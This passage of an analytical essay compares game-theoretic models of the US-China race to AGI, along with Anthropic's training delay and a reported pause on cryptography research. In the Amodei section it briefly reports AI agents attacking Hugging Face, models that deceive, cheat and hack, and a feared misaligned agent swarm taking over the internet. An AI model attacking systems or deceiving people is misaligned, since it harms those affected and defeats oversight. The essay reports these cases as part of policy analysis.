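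At c = 3, the race is a coordination game, like the restaurant whose diners would rather not shout. If its rival slows down, a state gets 6 by slowing down too and 4.6 by accelerating, so it has no reason to break a joint slowdown. But if its rival accelerates, it does better by accelerating as well, getting 3 instead of 1.4.

With the same numbers, caution is the better choice as long as the state thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below 1 − 1.6/c. That threshold is 47 percent at c = 3 and 90 percent at c = 16. A government that takes the danger seriously enough can therefore stay cautious even if it strongly suspects that its rival will accelerate, but not if it is certain.

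The same formula shows what might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. One way is to make second place less bad. If B rises from 2 to 6, the gain from accelerating falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and even a c of 1 is enough to deter it. Another way is to persuade both governments that c is larger than they thought. Persuading only one may not work. Suppose Beijing believes c is 3 and Washington believes it is 1. Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, if it understands this, accelerates too. Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment amounts to a low estimate of c, and in this model one government with such an estimate is enough to start the race.

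### Whether caution by one state lowers the risk

In the RAND model, a state cannot make the world safer by being cautious alone. The full cost c applies as soon as one side accelerates, so if the rival is already racing, racing too adds no danger. This is the weakest-effort case from the previous section, and assuming it builds in the conclusion that a state should race when its rival does.

Suppose instead that each accelerating state adds 3 to the cost, so each state bears a cost of 3 if one races and 6 if both do. Joint racing is now worth 6 − 6 = 0, while a state that stays cautious alone still gets 1.4. Caution becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state races. With these numbers, this happens whenever the second racer adds more than 1.6 to the cost. Abraham and colleagues list this change among those that would alter their game, and it matters more than most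 of the others, but they do not work it out.

Which version is more accurate depends on whether the two countries' risks are separate or shared. The RAND assumption fits shared risks. It is also a fair approximation if only the first AGI matters and the racer is almost certain to build it.

### Playing more than once

States can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run in rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI, and both states then collect an interim return, for instance from selling ordinary AI products. If each state picks one pace and sticks to it, joint caution is stable when

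((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is the interim return per round when both states are cautious, and F is the return for a state that accelerates alone. With c = 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, C must exceed F by only 0.07.

A company that accelerates will probably sell more before AGI arrives. With c = 3, joint caution was stable in the one-off game, but it is no longer stable if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round and accelerating earns an extra 0.2 per round. The further away AGI seems, the more ordinary profits count relative to the catastrophe.

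Joint caution is easier to sustain if each state can react to what the other has done. Suppose both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Writing D for the interim return when both accelerate, neither gains by cheating if

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If the interim returns are all equal, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). A state that cheats has an advantage for only one round, after which both states race and the full cost is still to come. At c = 1, which made the one-off game a prisoner's dilemma, joint caution now holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 percent.

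A round here is the time the other side needs to notice cheating and respond. If detection takes two years and AGI could arrive in one, the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating.

### The "suicide region"

In the RAND model, joint caution is possible if the potential catastrophe is large enough. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether states deploy AGI.

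Tan compares the positions of the state that deploys first and the state that doesn't. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of the investment, π the probability that the system turns out safe, and D the damage that each state suffers if it doesn't. In a winner-takes-all race, the two expect:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The damage, D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe harms a state that holds back as much as the one that caused it. D therefore cancels out when a state compares the two lines to decide whether it would rather be first, and it prefers to be first whenever V is greater than I/π. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region.

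With π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, the region runs from 2 to 12. If AGI is worth 8, the first state expects −2 and the second −5, so each rushes to deploy a system that it expects will do it more harm than good. Raising D to 100 leaves the lower threshold at 2 and raises the upper one to 102, so a greater danger widens the range in which states act against their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face a common danger and find the opposite, that high risk rules out a perpetual race.

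The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys, which would give both of them 0. Tan omits it on purpose, taking the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues let each state choose at the outset. The two models still agree on what happens once the rival accelerates, because c then cancels out in the RAND table too, and a state does better by joining in. Tan's result therefore applies to a state that no longer expects its rival to hold back.

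The cancellation also requires both states' systems to be equally likely to be safe. If a state thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D × (π of its own system − π of the rival's). Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest incentive to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei's argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier, where it can influence the industry's safety standards, and in Elon Musk's argument for founding xAI.

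The premium can also be negative. Suppose a state's rushed system would be safe with probability 0.4, while its rival's, developed without pressure, would be safe with probability 0.6. With I = 1 and D = 10, the value at which the state would want to deploy first rises from 2.5 to 7.5. Whether fear of catastrophe speeds up or slows down the race therefore depends on which side each state considers more careful, and governments rarely think it is their rival.

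Tan's preferred remedies are liability and sharing the prize. A state that had to post a bond before deploying an uncertified system would face a cost that its rival did not, so the damage would no longer cancel out. The bond would have to be twice the damage to each state to match what is best for both together, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that if the damage is global ruin. States also have no court to hold the money.

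The same formula applies to sharing the prize. With π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, the second state would need about 45 percent of the value. A country that believes AGI will bring dominance is unlikely to promise its rival that much, or to be believed if it did. Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would be a useful warning, since it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. That holds if each government believes the other will race no matter what, but a disaster that changed those expectations could still matter a great deal.

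### The case that racing defeats itself

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revises its payoffs step by step. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for one state | Advocates' view | After counting the risks of racing | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
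|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joint racing is worth less to states because aligning AI successfully would remove only one of several dangers. A government or a small group could still misuse an AGI that obeyed it perfectly. A rival that feared domination might start a war to prevent it. Racing also takes away the time societies need to pass laws and adapt institutions.

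Racing weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and a developer that can't stop gains little from learning that it is. Researchers also have half as long to study each generation of systems if development goes twice as fast.

Winning the race is less valuable if being first doesn't bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, and it may not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could require a very large lead, and rivals can shorten a lead by stealing a model or sabotaging a data centre. Recursive self-improvement might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the system, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

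These arguments make racing look considerably worse, but much depends on the last step, which raises the payoff from 3 to 5 when neither state races. Before that step, with only the prize reduced, a state facing a cautious rival gets 3 whether it races or not, and a state facing a racing rival gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. The last step makes caution strictly better against a cautious rival, but it relies on benefits from cooperation and deterrence that governments have yet to secure. On the other hand, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't lower a lone racer's payoff to account for the extra danger, and if they did, restraint would look better at an earlier step.

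They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, and they consider such certainty unrealistic. They think a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so believing in a race can cause one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions that motivate racing. It argues that if superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, racing towards it risks both a great-power war and a loss of control, and mutual restraint is the only sound course. The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

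*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest by asking when a state should pause even if its rival doesn't. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winning state raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which may be much more than 1.

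For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they examine, their formulas give the following results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If C is above 8.9, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

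The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win. They fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence doubles, because a sprint is then less certain to succeed. When one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

On these figures, someone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should pause alone. In Tan's analysis, D cancels out, so no value of D would justify pausing alone. The results differ because a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win, which it does about 18 percent of the time against an equally capable racer. A pause by one state therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to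 a moratorium. A state that stopped development entirely could not win, so its pause would leave the risk at 15 percent, and racing would again be the best reply to a racer.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They point to opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the government institutes that followed. But Trump has since rescinded one of their main examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and worry among experts and voters has not reliably turned into a willingness to slow down.

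### The assumptions that divide them

| Model | The rival's choice | Can one careful state lower the risk? | Best reply to a rival that is sure to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Open | No | Race |
| Tan | Will deploy if it can | Only by being safer and deploying first | Race |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Open, and influenced by one's own | Yes, by making a race less likely | No stand taken, though their payoffs favour racing |
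| Roussel and colleagues | Open | Yes, if it wins | Pause if a catastrophe is bad enough |

Even the critics of racing have little to reassure a state that is certain its rival will race. Their better argument is that the state shouldn't be certain, and the evidence that Beijing puts adoption first gives this some support. But a government doesn't have to be certain to start racing. In the RAND example with c = 3, it has reason to race if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to accelerate.

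All of these models also treat the risk of catastrophe as a single number that governments know. In practice, officials' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and those who have invested their careers or money in speed have a motive to give low ones. Better evidence about the danger might therefore encourage restraint as much as changing the payoffs would, provided both governments accept it.

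### How competing companies set a country's pace

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI. In the United States, the companies mostly decide for themselves, and they compete with each other as well as with China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this domestic race, which could make a country "accelerate" even if no one in its government chose to.

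In Gan's model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

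Two forces push the three laboratories to go too fast. The first is competition for commercial leadership, in which a laboratory that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. The second is an externality, because each laboratory's speed endangers all three businesses but the laboratory counts only its own third of the loss. Gan removes these forces separately and together, and compares the results with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories.

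| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts the whole danger it causes, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) The contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the externality can be removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes only 39 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger will run three times the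 risk for the same prize.

These figures are much less solid than they look, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. The same example supplied the three companies and the judgment that mandatory safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and set the strength of the competition so that they would choose that share. The model therefore calculates how much longer the same laboratories would take under a common rule if the scenario were right, but it can't show that a race takes 18 months.

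The answer depends on the scenario. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and the externality becomes the larger part. A takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed lasts 84 months under the common rule. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed spending.

The 69 months are also probably longer than any government would accept. The laboratories in the model care only about the value of their business at the end of the takeoff, so the model leaves out the patients and customers who wait for better AI. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 percent risk, which is still much lower than 75 percent.

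A single laboratory can achieve much less by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Better safety work alone also has a limited effect, because the laboratories respond to lower risk by racing faster. If each spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing risk would fall to about 54 percent. The White House Accord lets each company set its own pace, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

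Complete openness would have the same effect as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added to the shared frontier. But in practice laboratories publish late and omit details, and what they release also helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model does not include.

Rival states have no government above them that can bind them all, as companies in one country do. The United States and China could each impose a common rule on their own laboratories without a treaty, but the race between the two countries would remain. Gan's case with two laboratories is a rough analogy for that race, with a takeoff of 28 months and a 53 percent risk. The prize in Gan's case is commercial leadership, however, and a government that fears domination may care far more about being first. When Gan makes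 the contest among three laboratories twice as decisive, the laboratories put everything but the 5 percent reserved for safety into capability, and the takeoff lasts less than 15 months.

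## What one state's restraint achieves if its rival keeps going

If a rival is certain to race, racing too is the better choice in most of the models in the previous section. Many people in the American AI industry want a middle course, in which the more careful country stays ahead and uses part of its lead to make AI safe. Whether that can work depends on how long the lead lasts once the leader slows down, and on how much danger the follower's systems create in the meantime.

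### The case for a careful leader

The case against restraint is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so a country that stops only leaves the job to someone else. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such AI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

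That premise alone would justify going as fast as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for going more slowly while keeping the American lead. He thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

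Amodei also argues that the careful side should be at the frontier when it slows down. He thinks that when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so there is something to study. Advocates of racing add that capable AI could do much of the alignment research itself. On this view, a country has to keep up if it wants to choose when to stop, and stopping too early wastes the time it gains.

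Roger Dearnaley illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when the careful developer builds AI quickly, and 60 percent when anyone else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. The difference is Tan's "saviour premium", and it disappears if the rival would also have an 80 percent chance of success at its own pace.

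Amodei denies that he wants to build safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run this race to the top, and so induces its competitors to run both races. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. The same objection applies to countries. Washington can't easily convince Beijing that it is hurrying only so that it can be careful later, because Beijing can see the hurry but not the intention behind it.

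The other common reply is that the lead is too short to make AI safe enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Some critics of the careful-leader strategy therefore accept it as a fallback, so it matters how slowly the United States could go without losing.

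### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate what one state's restraint achieves if its rival keeps going. A follower six months behind may take longer than six months to catch up after the leader stops, because part of the follower's speed comes from the leader.

In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion, the flow of knowledge and methods from the leader, also closes a fixed share, *d*, of the remaining gap each month. When the gap is *G*, the follower therefore advances by *a* + *dG* per month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research.

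The gap closes after

T = ln(1 + u) / d

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts (dG/a, with G the gap at that moment). Gan calls T the catch-up time. The larger u is, the more the catch-up time exceeds the original lead.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If diffusion supplies about 80 percent of its progress (u = 3.92) and d is 0.133, then T = ln(4.92)/0.133, or 12 months.

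| Months after the leader halts | Gap left, as % of the original | Follower's speed, in % of the original gap per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower slows as it closes the gap. At its starting speed it would catch up in six months, but in that time it closes only about two thirds of the gap, and the last third takes about another six months.

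Gan took both the six-month lead and the twelve months it lasts from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion from leader to follower would reconcile them, so the result isn't evidence that a six-month lead is really worth a year. In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, diffusion would have to account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, with 10.6 percent of the gap closing each month. Nobody has measured that share. If it were 61 percent, the same lead would last 9.1 months, and at 41 percent it would last 7.6. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in exactly six months.

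Anthropic's accusations of distillation and the recent delays at Moonshot and Z.AI suggest that Chinese companies draw heavily on American work. Catching up could therefore plausibly take them longer than the length of the American lead, but the evidence isn't enough to determine whether it would take twice as long or one and a quarter times as long.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down instead of halting may never lose its lead. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/d, the size at which both advance at the same speed. The follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a, but it does get closer, which leaves the leader less time to react if something changes.

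In Gan's calibration, this condition is very easy to meet. At the same date and capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match that speed with under 2 percent of the computing power it normally uses for research. A racing leader puts half of its computing power into capability research, so the minimum is about 0.86 percent of its total computing power.

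Even this low threshold rules out the slowdown that looked best in Gan's model of competing American laboratories. The common rule in that slowdown allowed only 0.06 percent, and a leader bound by it would lose its lead to a foreign follower after about 13.6 months.

The minimum research share is low, at 0.86 percent, because the follower is calibrated to be weak, with its own research achieving about as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. That assumption would be wrong for a country whose companies train models of three trillion parameters, unless nearly everything they know came from abroad. If diffusion supplied only 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, its own research would run at 42 percent of the leader's pace, and the minimum research share would rise to almost 9 percent.

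However, a country that falls behind for a while can still win. In Gan's calibrated model, a leader that halts for 36 months loses its lead, but it restarts with three more years' worth of computing power and still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. The follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from. This result assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the leader does, so investors would have to keep paying for data centres during a three-year halt. If they did, a temporary Chinese lead would matter only if Beijing could use it for something decisive before the Americans caught up.

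### Which domestic rules lower the risk

Gan compares several rules a government could use to slow its own laboratories, assuming that the follower races throughout. The results are based on the same worked example as the model of competing laboratories, and they illustrate a scenario rather than forecast what will happen.

The global figure counts a catastrophe in either country. The two middle columns divide this figure by where the catastrophe starts, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding. The last column drops an assumption discussed in the next part of this section.

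| The leader's policy | Global risk | Starts with the leader | Starts with the follower | Global risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research computing moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing moved to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Full speed, with 25% of computing on safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
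| 5% on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% on research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| A ceiling on the monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

The 12-month pause does best in the main version. The leader restarts just as the follower catches up. If both countries paused for the same 12 months, the global risk would fall only slightly further, to 27 percent, though a joint pause could last longer.

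Most of the benefit of a pause comes from what the leader does during it. By Gan's formulas, moving the research computing into safety for a year produces enough knowledge to cut the danger at every later stage by almost 90 percent. If the computing goes to customers instead, the cut is about 40 percent, and the global risk stays at 71 percent. Even without slowing down, a leader can lower the global risk from 80 to 57 percent by moving computing power from customers to safety. This reduces revenue but not the lead, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject it.

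The rule with 0.85 percent on research makes the leader's own systems very safe but leaves the world at 67 percent. The takeoff lasts 47 months under this rule, and the follower runs dangerous systems for much of that time.

### Why slowing down late backfires

A ceiling on monthly risk lets developers go as fast as they like until the estimated chance of catastrophe in a month reaches the limit, then requires them to slow down enough to stay under it. If we count only the leader's own frontier, the ceiling lowers the risk from 75 to 65 percent, but it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when we include the follower.

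The timing of the danger causes the reversal. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second, because better models make research faster. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in those last three months.

If the leader pauses at the start, it gains months to build up safety knowledge while its models are at their weakest. Its stock of computing power also grows during the pause, so after restarting it needs only about 11 months to complete the takeoff, finishing in month 23 instead of month 18. It passes quickly through the most dangerous levels of capability, with much more safety knowledge than it would otherwise have had, and the follower has little time to reach those levels.

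The ceiling has no effect while the models are weak, but it holds the leader back near the top of the capability range. The follower has no ceiling and diffusion keeps improving its models, so it now spends months with systems almost as capable as the leader's. It also learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. Its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percent.

A rule that makes researchers work with older models has a similar effect. Early in the takeoff, a model from a few months ago is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule causes little delay. Later, when capability is rising fast, an older model is far weaker, so the rule causes more delay, and at the worst time. The rule lowers the risk on the leader's own frontier from 75 to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87 percent.

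The rule with 5 percent on research and 25 percent on safety does much better, at 41 percent, because it spreads the delay over the whole period. But its success depends on how strong the follower is. If the follower's own research ran at 42 percent of the leader's pace, as in the case above, Gan's equations imply that the follower would overtake the leader within two years, while the leader would need 33 months to finish.

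The advantage of stopping early also depends on the model's assumption that a month of safety research is equally useful whether researchers are studying weak or strong systems. Amodei would probably dispute this. If he is right that researchers learn little from weak systems, a pause at the start achieves less than the table shows, and a later one achieves more. Gan notes that different assumptions about safety research could change the results, but doesn't report a ranking for this case. In a slower takeoff, which takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the leader does best to wait until month 14.8 before pausing, and the global risk is 49 percent instead of 29.

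The warning still seems right for a regulator. A rule that works well by every domestic measure can leave the country's own residents in more danger, because they are also exposed to the follower's systems. Whether late caution is harmful, though, depends on what happens after the leader finishes.

### If finishing first doesn't end the danger

The main version of Gan's model assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both countries, perhaps through what Gan calls a "defensive intervention". This could mean using AI to contain the other country's dangerous systems, which remains unproven, or shutting down the other country's programme, which is close to the domination that each government fears.

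Without this assumption, the follower continues to the end of its own takeoff, and the global risk is much higher under almost every rule. The risk is 99 percent with racing and 94 percent with the 12-month pause, which had looked promising under the assumption. The follower's systems become as dangerous as before, but the leader's success no longer stops them.

The ceiling also stops doing harm, but only because the risk is 99 percent with or without it. The rule about older models gives 97 percent. So the reversal depends on the assumption that finishing first makes everyone safe. Under that assumption, a late delay does harm because it postpones the point at which everyone is safe. Otherwise the follower will pass through the dangerous stage anyway, and a delay by the leader changes little.

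The ranking of the better rules also changes. A steady slowdown with 5 percent on research now beats the pause, at 86 percent against 94 percent. The slowest rule that keeps the lead does best, at 67 percent, because the follower has less to copy, so it takes longer to finish and gains more safety knowledge on the way. In both versions, steady restraint combined with a large share for safety lowers the global risk, and a late ceiling or a ban on newer models is never among the best choices.

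The follower's safety becomes much more important than the leader's timing. Gan repeats the calculation twice, once with a follower that learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and once with a follower that still learns more slowly but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

| The leader's policy | Follower learns at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the leader's normal rate | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
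|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% on research, 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

A pause by the leader alone lowers risk by 5 percentage points if the follower ignores what the leader learns, and by 47 points if the follower adopts half of it. The careful-leader plan therefore works far better if the leader publishes its safety methods and a racing rival can use them without much expense or delay. The leader would then be sharing these methods while trying to stop its rival from copying everything else. Some alignment methods also make models more useful, so sharing them may give up some of the leader's advantage.

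In all of these simulations, the follower's path is fixed, whether the leader speeds up, pauses or publishes. A real Chinese government might speed up if it saw a chance to overtake, or slow down if the pressure eased, and we can't tell which from Gan's percentages.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most visible act of restraint by a leading developer so far was small. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. According to the account StanislavKrym quotes, no safety incident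 prompted the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. However, Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's staff and existing AI models kept finding improvements that the training run starting in January can use.

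So the delay barely weakened the United States' position in its contest with China, and for the same reason it gained almost no time. The delay may still do some good. Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which in Gan's model is the part of a pause that matters. Better security also makes it harder for a follower to catch up by stealing a model. Another commenter on the same post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs, and outsiders have no good way to check.

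Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, though research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and reports similar delays for superintelligence, 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait.

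These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when he thinks the driver should stop.

The waiting period is a mild form of the rule about older models, which raised global risk in Gan's table. At 14 days, the effect is probably too small to matter in either direction. A wait of 60 to 90 days deserves more thought, because the delay is about as long as the lower estimates of the American lead. The lead would shrink by less than the full delay, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project finds waiting periods promising but prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI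 research, which would spread the delay more evenly. Gan's ranking agrees, but this is weak confirmation because Gan's numbers come largely from the same group.

Anthropic's caution also shows that one company can do little for a country. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, rather than asking their employers to slow down first.

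### The reported pause on cryptography research

A government can also hold back one dangerous line of research and let the rest continue. The United States may have tried this in 2026 with cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

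The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has since disputed reports that it requested a pause (Maura Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the voluntary accord is not the only check on what American laboratories build, but Congress and the public can't judge how well the other check works because it is secret.

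Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research and use it to break encryption. In Gan's model, this is diffusion. When theft is the rival's quickest route to a discovery, the leader also slows the rival by not making it, but if the rival can make the discovery independently, the leader's pause only gives the rival time to catch up.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects on this second ground. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure, so that engineers have time to protect systems before details of a weakness become public. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and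 because cryptographers learn which systems to trust by attacking them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic's experience supports her. The companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had discovered weaknesses independently of each other. If two American laboratories can do that at about the same time, a Chinese laboratory some months behind probably can too, once its models are good enough. In that case, a pause would delay the discovery by months at most.

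Those months could still be useful, because defenders already know how to fix the problem. The weaknesses do not affect newer encryption standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand quantum computers, and the NSA has urged a faster move to them. Installing them requires no new science, whereas nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, so a few months of delay can achieve more for encryption than for AI development as a whole. But the NSA can only advise most of the companies and foreign governments that still use the older encryption, and a pause helps them only if they replace it before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

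## Whether strict national rules spread abroad or are undercut

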